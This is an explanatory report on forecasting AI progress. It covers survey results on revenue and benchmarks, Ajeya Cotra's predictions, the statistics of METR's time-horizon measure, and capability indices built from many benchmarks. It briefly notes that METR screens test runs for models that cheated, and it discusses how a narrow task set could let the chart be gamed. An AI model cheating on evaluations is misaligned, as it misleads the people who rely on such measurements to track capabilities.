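Respondents' largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question in the survey. A copy of the question on Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), had a median of $15.7 billion, though from only seven forecasters.

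Respondents could have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when a company is growing. The reviewer at Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full-year total, while the rest were too vague to tell. The survey form also gave annualised figures, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth rate would have got an annualised forecast.

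An outdated starting point explains more of the gap, as it did on Cybench. The form gave a total of $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the number on the form. The same growth from the correct number gives about $22 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap. The rest remains because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

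Treating the companies' revenue as a single total may have hidden how fast that total could grow. Epoch AI later fitted separate trends and found growth of about 3.4 times a year at OpenAI and 10 times at Anthropic. At those rates, their revenues at the end of 2024, $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion, would grow to a total of about $28 billion a year later, close to the outcome. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because the trends include data from after the survey, but it shows how a small company growing very quickly can raise the growth rate of the total. The companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays and OpenAI records only its own share, which Epoch AI says inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

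By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem. In 2024, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. Some respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and safety fears to raise concern. The measure is crude, since it covers all of technology and misses anyone who worries about AI but names only other problems. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

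### Cotra's entry and the question of timelines

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She made them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's results soon made her evidence out of date. She also somewhat overestimated public concern. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, but by her figures it reached $30.5 billion.

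Cotra notes that this reverses the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the 2025 total, which was very close to her forecast of $17 billion. But she concluded that the misreading hadn't caused her error, since she must have reached the number by multiplying the annualised figure on the form. With the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, she considers her forecast only somewhat too low.

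The AI Futures Project points out that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. There is reason to doubt this inference, because respondents who expected such AI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.39). If both groups can forecast the scores, the scores don't establish which group is right about the date.

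People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades because he considers benchmarks a weaker guide to general ability. RE-Bench problems, for instance, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. The revenue figures are some evidence against Erdil's view, because they suggest that AI became commercially useful faster than even this optimistic group expected, but they don't measure how much AI research work a model could take over.

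### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI boosts people's work. Several questions now use broader measures. One is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. Another is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon, calculated by fitting a line to a year of record-setting models so that one unusual result matters less. A third uses a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which measures attitudes to AI much more directly than Gallup's question.

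The rules also deal with some of the problems of 2025. The organisers can adjust for a change in the index's method, count a model released in 2026 but tested later, and reject a score if multiple attempts gave the AI an unfair advantage. On the two AI performance questions, an AI system's computing power may cost no more than a person's wages for the same work. If the AI solves six tasks, for example, the organisers add up the human cost of the six cheapest tasks, then add the cost of the most expensive of those six for each task the AI failed. With ten tasks that would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 in wages, the budget would be $210 plus four times $60, or $450.

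Separately from the survey, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet on the same questions. In March 2026, the median on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was between 170 and 175, compared with a top score of 154 at the start of the year. The median on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was between 3.5 and 4 months. In April, traders on *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* expected public sentiment to stay negative, with a median between −20 and −10 points, compared with −11 in the previous poll.

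In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra again published her own median forecasts for the end of the year: 169 on the Epoch index, $110 billion in combined annualised revenue and 2% on the Gallup question. An index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but she expected the actual figure to be nearer 80%, because progress tends to slow as scores approach the maximum. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Cotra's 80th percentile for revenue was $300 billion, so a final figure well above her median could still fall within the range she considered plausible.

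Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. One task she thought AI probably wouldn't manage was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. Five months before the deadline, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided that this forecast had failed. She then wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that, on closer inspection, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her forecast for METR's time horizon had already looked too low by early March.

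## METR's time horizon and the forecasts drawn from it

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so their trend lines eventually flatten whether or not AI progress slows. METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem, since the length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and the model usually works several times faster.

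Forecasters can extend the trend with just two numbers, the latest horizon and the doubling time. But both are estimates, and by 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose solutions a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses expert estimates.

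The professionals generally get the same instructions as the AI and know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks someone who did the same work every day would probably be faster. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

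Next, METR runs the model several times on every task, using a scaffold it has chosen on a separate set of practice tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that the token budget was large enough. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = σ(a − b·log₂ t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

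Here a reflects the model's overall ability, and b (the slope) is how fast its chances of success fall each time the task length t doubles. The fitted values of a and b are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight given to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The chance of success is 50% where a − b·log₂ t = 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

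For example, if t is in minutes, a = 3.8 and b = 0.4, the horizon is 2^9.5, or about 724 minutes (12 hours). The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 65 minutes. In a technical note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The curve describes averages and hides large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because two fitted numbers determine the whole curve. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. Success on harder tasks flattens the fitted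 curve, which lowers its predictions for easier ones.

### Why a small gain can double the horizon

When b is small, the curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, so a slight rise in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. Suppose the model in the example improves from 50% to 60% on 12-hour tasks, and its odds of success improve by the same proportion at every other length. This raises a from 3.8 to 4.2 and doubles the horizon to 2^10.5 minutes, or about 24 hours. If b were 0.8, the same gain would raise the horizon only to about 17 hours. In general, raising a by d multiplies the horizon by 2^(d/b).

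The estimate of b can depend on tasks that have little to do with the horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so the fitting program flattens the curve to allow for them. METR tested the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the program could fit a steeper curve. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. When METR gave every model the same slope, the fitted curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than when each model had its own slope.

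A few hard tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that also appeared in the AI Digest survey. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can influence the result.

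The post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about an earlier version of the chart. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models, and most were hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, which laboratories already train their models to solve. One or two more successes could therefore raise the horizon considerably without the model becoming much better at other work. The post doesn't accuse the laboratories of training for the chart, but they have commercial reasons to improve at the same tasks, which could have the same effect.

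METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and says it can often double or halve a horizon. The choice of curve matters less, since reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is within METR's published intervals.

### The doubling-time arithmetic

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the fitted horizon doubles every D months, a leading model released m months after one with horizon h should have a horizon of h × 2^(m/D).

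Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, by the end of 2026, 13 months after that release. If it doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, it will reach 5 × 2^(13/3.6), or about 61 hours. Both forecasts assume that Opus 4.5 was exactly on the trend line.

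METR's own data support both rates, depending on which models and tasks are included in the fit. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, for example where the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision, and the horizon each implies for the end of 2026. The projections start from a horizon of five hours and are rounded to the nearest five hours.

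| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Implied horizon | Doubling time, revised suite | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 197 days | 20 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 25 hours | 131 days | 40 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 60 hours | 89 days | 110 hours |

METR usually rounds the long-run doubling time of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The trend fitted to the revised task suite starts in 2019 and still uses old estimates for the earliest models, because METR didn't retest them.

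The fits from 2023 changed because the revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

The fits from 2023 and 2024 include a period when doublings may have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold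 increases. On the revised suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, so leading models passed through the easier range between those dates.

Growth didn't slow after that stretch, as it should have if the stretch explained the fast trend. Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies one doubling every 3.7 months between the two models. Two models are a small sample, and Opus 4.5's 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, but the comparison suggests that the easy tasks don't fully explain the faster rate.

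### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR published the revised suite, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might recently have sped up.

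Starting from five hours, her median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months, and the range from 15 to 40 hours implies doubling times between 8.2 and 4.3 months. On the old suite, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days (5.4 months), close to her median. The revised suite gives 131 days (4.3 months) for the same period, which matches her 80th percentile. Replacing some tasks therefore made her forecast look low before any new model had appeared.

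METR then estimated that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 32 in ten months. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double every 3.3 months.

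The 12-hour estimate was too uncertain to justify the change by itself. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by February, which is within that interval. The interval overstates the uncertainty in comparing the two models, because most of that uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. But Cotra, who now works at METR, also didn't take the exact figure literally.

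Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and moved a large game to another programming language. These jobs would have taken a person weeks or months, but they were unusually well specified, so she treated them as evidence about a narrower kind of work than METR's tasks.

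A few months earlier, forecasters had erred in the other direction. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. On such a path, the horizon might have reached eight hours by that month, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate. Because the series was short and noisy, it reasonably supported both the scenario that was too fast in August and the median forecast that looked too slow by March.

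### What a months-long task would mean

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful once it reaches several weeks of work. People can't usefully divide a one-hour task such as finding a single bug, because each step depends on what they have just learned. An eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game is a little easier to divide, but the parts still affect one another. A month-long software project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and companies nearly always split projects that take years of work among several people.

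A project that would take one person a year may therefore be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If all long projects were like this, an AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work while others did it and kept records. Its time horizon would jump from a couple of weeks to no clear limit, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would be far too low.

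Cotra thinks dividing a large project into smaller tasks probably won't work completely, because people on such a project benefit from an overall understanding that written instructions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than human teams would, so the approach might work for many software projects. She guesses that a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be closer to a true year-long task.

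One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If ten people could finish a ten-month project in six weeks, the project would count as a six-week task, which would stop easily divided projects from inflating the scale. But METR already struggles to get human times for long tasks, and timing whole teams would cost much more.

### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

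The revised suite was already short of hard tasks in January. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours was now beyond what the suite could reliably measure.

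A month later, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. This supports the trend much less than a measured horizon would, because a model well above the trend could also have solved those tasks.

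On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks are far longer than the original ones and some are more open-ended. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. The summary puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at about four months, in line with the revised suite's trend from 2023.

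Models were weaker at work that needed judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that laboratories improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is easier when a computer can check the answer than when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

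Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs produced by AI useful. But the same article quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 at this task as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. METR's rating is the better guide to the trend, and it shows clear improvement.

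METR's tests of individual models show a similar contrast. Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and sometimes misread subtle instructions on hard ones. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, although METR approved the final text.

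Forecasters can't yet draw a trend line from the results on judgement. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" over a year shows a direction but not a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

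Forecasts based on the time horizon are therefore about well-specified technical tasks. Time horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends but have very different lengths, and researchers fit separate horizons to hacking tasks. Some critics argue that the horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle (e.g. Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

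### The case for a curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a flattening curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They plotted METR's time horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against release date and fitted a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had earlier reported that its own sigmoid fit had an inflection point far in the future.

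Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but this comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues chose its three parameters to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted two parameters to the horizon's logarithm. When error is measured in minutes, a 20-minute miss on a recent model counts far more than a threefold miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was only a few minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they tested both on the data used for fitting.

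They also propose a reason why growth in the time horizon could level off. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on the product of its base ability and a reasoning factor, each following its own sigmoid. Laboratories began to train reasoning explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They prove that, in a simplified version with several such technologies arriving at even intervals, the product grows roughly exponentially at first and flattens after the last technology matures. On this view, the past trend depended on new breakthroughs arriving as old ones ran out, and the data don't show that another will come.

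In the simplified version, the growth rate can only fall, because each technology stops contributing once it matures. But METR's doubling times became shorter, which means growth sped up. The full model can produce this speed-up because it assumes that reasoning adds nothing before o1 and a great deal afterwards. The paper's explanation of the recent acceleration therefore depends more on the arrival of reasoning than on the theorem.

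Later models give a direct test of the simple sigmoid, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. If the inflection point fell between those dates, at about 100 minutes, the curve should level off near 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same suite. It published that figure before the paper appeared, but the paper's data did not include the model.

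The ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid was too low. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is more than three times that ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above it. METR used the revised suite for this model, but the revision raised the horizons of recent models by 55% at most, too little to explain the gap. METR published the result eleven days after the date on the paper.

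The two-part model has held up longer because it puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. If base ability had already flattened, as the authors believe, the total could at most slightly more than double after June. Newsroom America's report of continued exponential growth and METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 both count against a plateau by November. But METR has too few reliable measurements at the top of the scale to rule out a slowdown that began in the summer.

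METR replies to such proposals that it has seen no evidence of exponential growth slowing. It adds that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The failed 200-minute ceiling is an example. The same argument limits what METR can conclude from its own trend line, because early data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule one out either.

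The analysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports this more cautious reading. It fits four growth curves to the revised suite's results and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Ge and colleagues themselves consider continued exponential growth plausible, and they present their curve mainly to show how fragile the forecasts are.

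Choosing between the curves therefore requires evidence about causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, estimates that horizons are growing tenfold a year and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Its author argues that laboratories have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and can't sustain that rate of increase once it makes up a large part of their computing budgets. This prediction can be checked against spending figures as well as test results, unlike a sigmoid fitted to the horizons alone.

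### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, although that time often comes from one or two attempts or from a guess. METR estimates in a technical note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

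The horizons themselves were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Doubling times are more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. On a logarithmic scale, all the points move up by the same distance, so the line through them is just as steep.

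Some corrections raise METR's time horizons and others lower them. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts at each task. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also notes that the longest recorded task times are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for that might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

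Errors that grow with task length could also change the measured doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. Recent models' horizons depend most on hard tasks, so their estimates would be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated, measured growth would instead be too fast.

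Because the horizon grows so quickly, even a fairly large error in measuring it can have a modest effect on a forecast date. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach 170 hours, about a month of full-time work, in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by about four months in the first case and eight in the second.

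The choice of doubling time matters more, and a robustness check on human times can't determine which one to use. ErnestScribbler's variations in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but METR's revision of its tasks shortened the doubling time from 2023 onward by about 20%. On the revised tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

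## Statistical forecasts from many benchmarks at once

METR's time horizon depends on one set of tasks, and replacing some of them changed the trend. A capability index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them. It can also measure progress for longer than any single benchmark can.

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost every question right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Forecasters can compare models across a wider range of ability by linking benchmarks of different difficulty, as long as some models have taken both an easier test and a harder one.

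### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make these links with a single equation. (The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study.) The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep and the benchmark separates models well, but only over a narrow range of ability. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that it also makes the results noisier, because it leaves fewer questions at each difficulty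 level.

Suppose testers have run two models on benchmarks A and B, and a third model only on B:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 88% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's ability is then the natural logarithm of its odds of success on A, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, for Model 1 and ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, for Model 2. Their log odds on B are about −2 and 0, so one extra unit of ability adds 2 to the log odds, which makes B's slope 2. Model 2 scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals Model 2's ability, 2.

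Model 3's log odds on B are about 2. Dividing that by the slope shows that its ability is 3, one unit above B's difficulty. The equation predicts that the model would have scored about 95% on A. A model with an ability of 4 would score 98%, so the two would be hard to distinguish using A.

Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise in ability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

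### The trend and changes in its pace

The ability of record-setting models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's gain is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending this trend by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a forecast that Ho and colleagues themselves call naive.

To make the number easier to interpret, they fitted a formula that converts ability into METR's time horizon, e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. They report a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30) for October 2028. However, the formula gives about 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4, which is 48 forty-hour weeks or 11 weeks of work around the clock, and neither matches the reported 17. They also fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so the projection is only a rough guide.

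The paper also tests what the same method would have forecast in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and finds that it would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The paper uses that date because it was the hardest case for the method, so the small error is encouraging, though this is only one test.

They then simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace stayed the same. If there were a 10% chance of a real doubling, and the method always detected it, more than three quarters of its alarms would still be false.

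On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times, just short of the authors' threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change, and notes that METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. This agreement makes a false alarm less likely, though many of the same models set the records on both measures.

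### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated index based on the same equation. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so a trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the index. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

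The index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. A model's ability must rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

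In summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval: 159.3 to 165.8). Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than a point lower, so the order at the top was uncertain.

Cotra based her forecast of 169 for the end of 2026 on a top score of 154 and recent growth of 15.5 points a year. In the six months before Fable 5's release, the record rose at an annual rate of about 15 points. To reach 169, it then had to rise another 6.5 points in just under seven months, or about 12 points a year. That is slightly slower than the trend, so by that measure her forecast was on course.

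Cotra's forecast for the index was hard to reconcile from the start with her forecast for METR's time horizon, which already looked too low by March. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Cotra expected a 15-point gain, which implies three doublings, from 5 hours to 40, well above her median forecast of 24 hours. She had based her index forecast on the recent trend but her time horizon forecast mostly on the slower trend since 2019, and the recent trend has been more accurate so far.

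Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in the version Cotra used and 153.1 in the later one. That 0.9-point drop equals almost a month of progress, enough to change the answer to a forecasting question when the result is close.

### Testing a forecasting method on past data

A backtest checks a forecasting method by hiding the later part of a data set, forecasting it from the earlier part and measuring the error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. It used 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning. It divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

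Two of the methods predicted scores directly, from either the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either the model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating that LM Arena calculates from users' votes, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The table gives errors in percentage points as root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

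| Measure of ability | Predicted from release date | Predicted from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The most accurate method used release date to estimate PC-1. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues instead used release date and Elo, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. They forecast January 2026 scores on three of the benchmarks from the AI Digest survey, which had closed a month before they published.

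| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public scaffolds | Survey median | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best scores anyone reported, so on the first two benchmarks they test the forecasts for the best scaffolds. Those forecasts were almost the same as the medians from the survey of several hundred people. They missed in the same directions as the medians, by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench.

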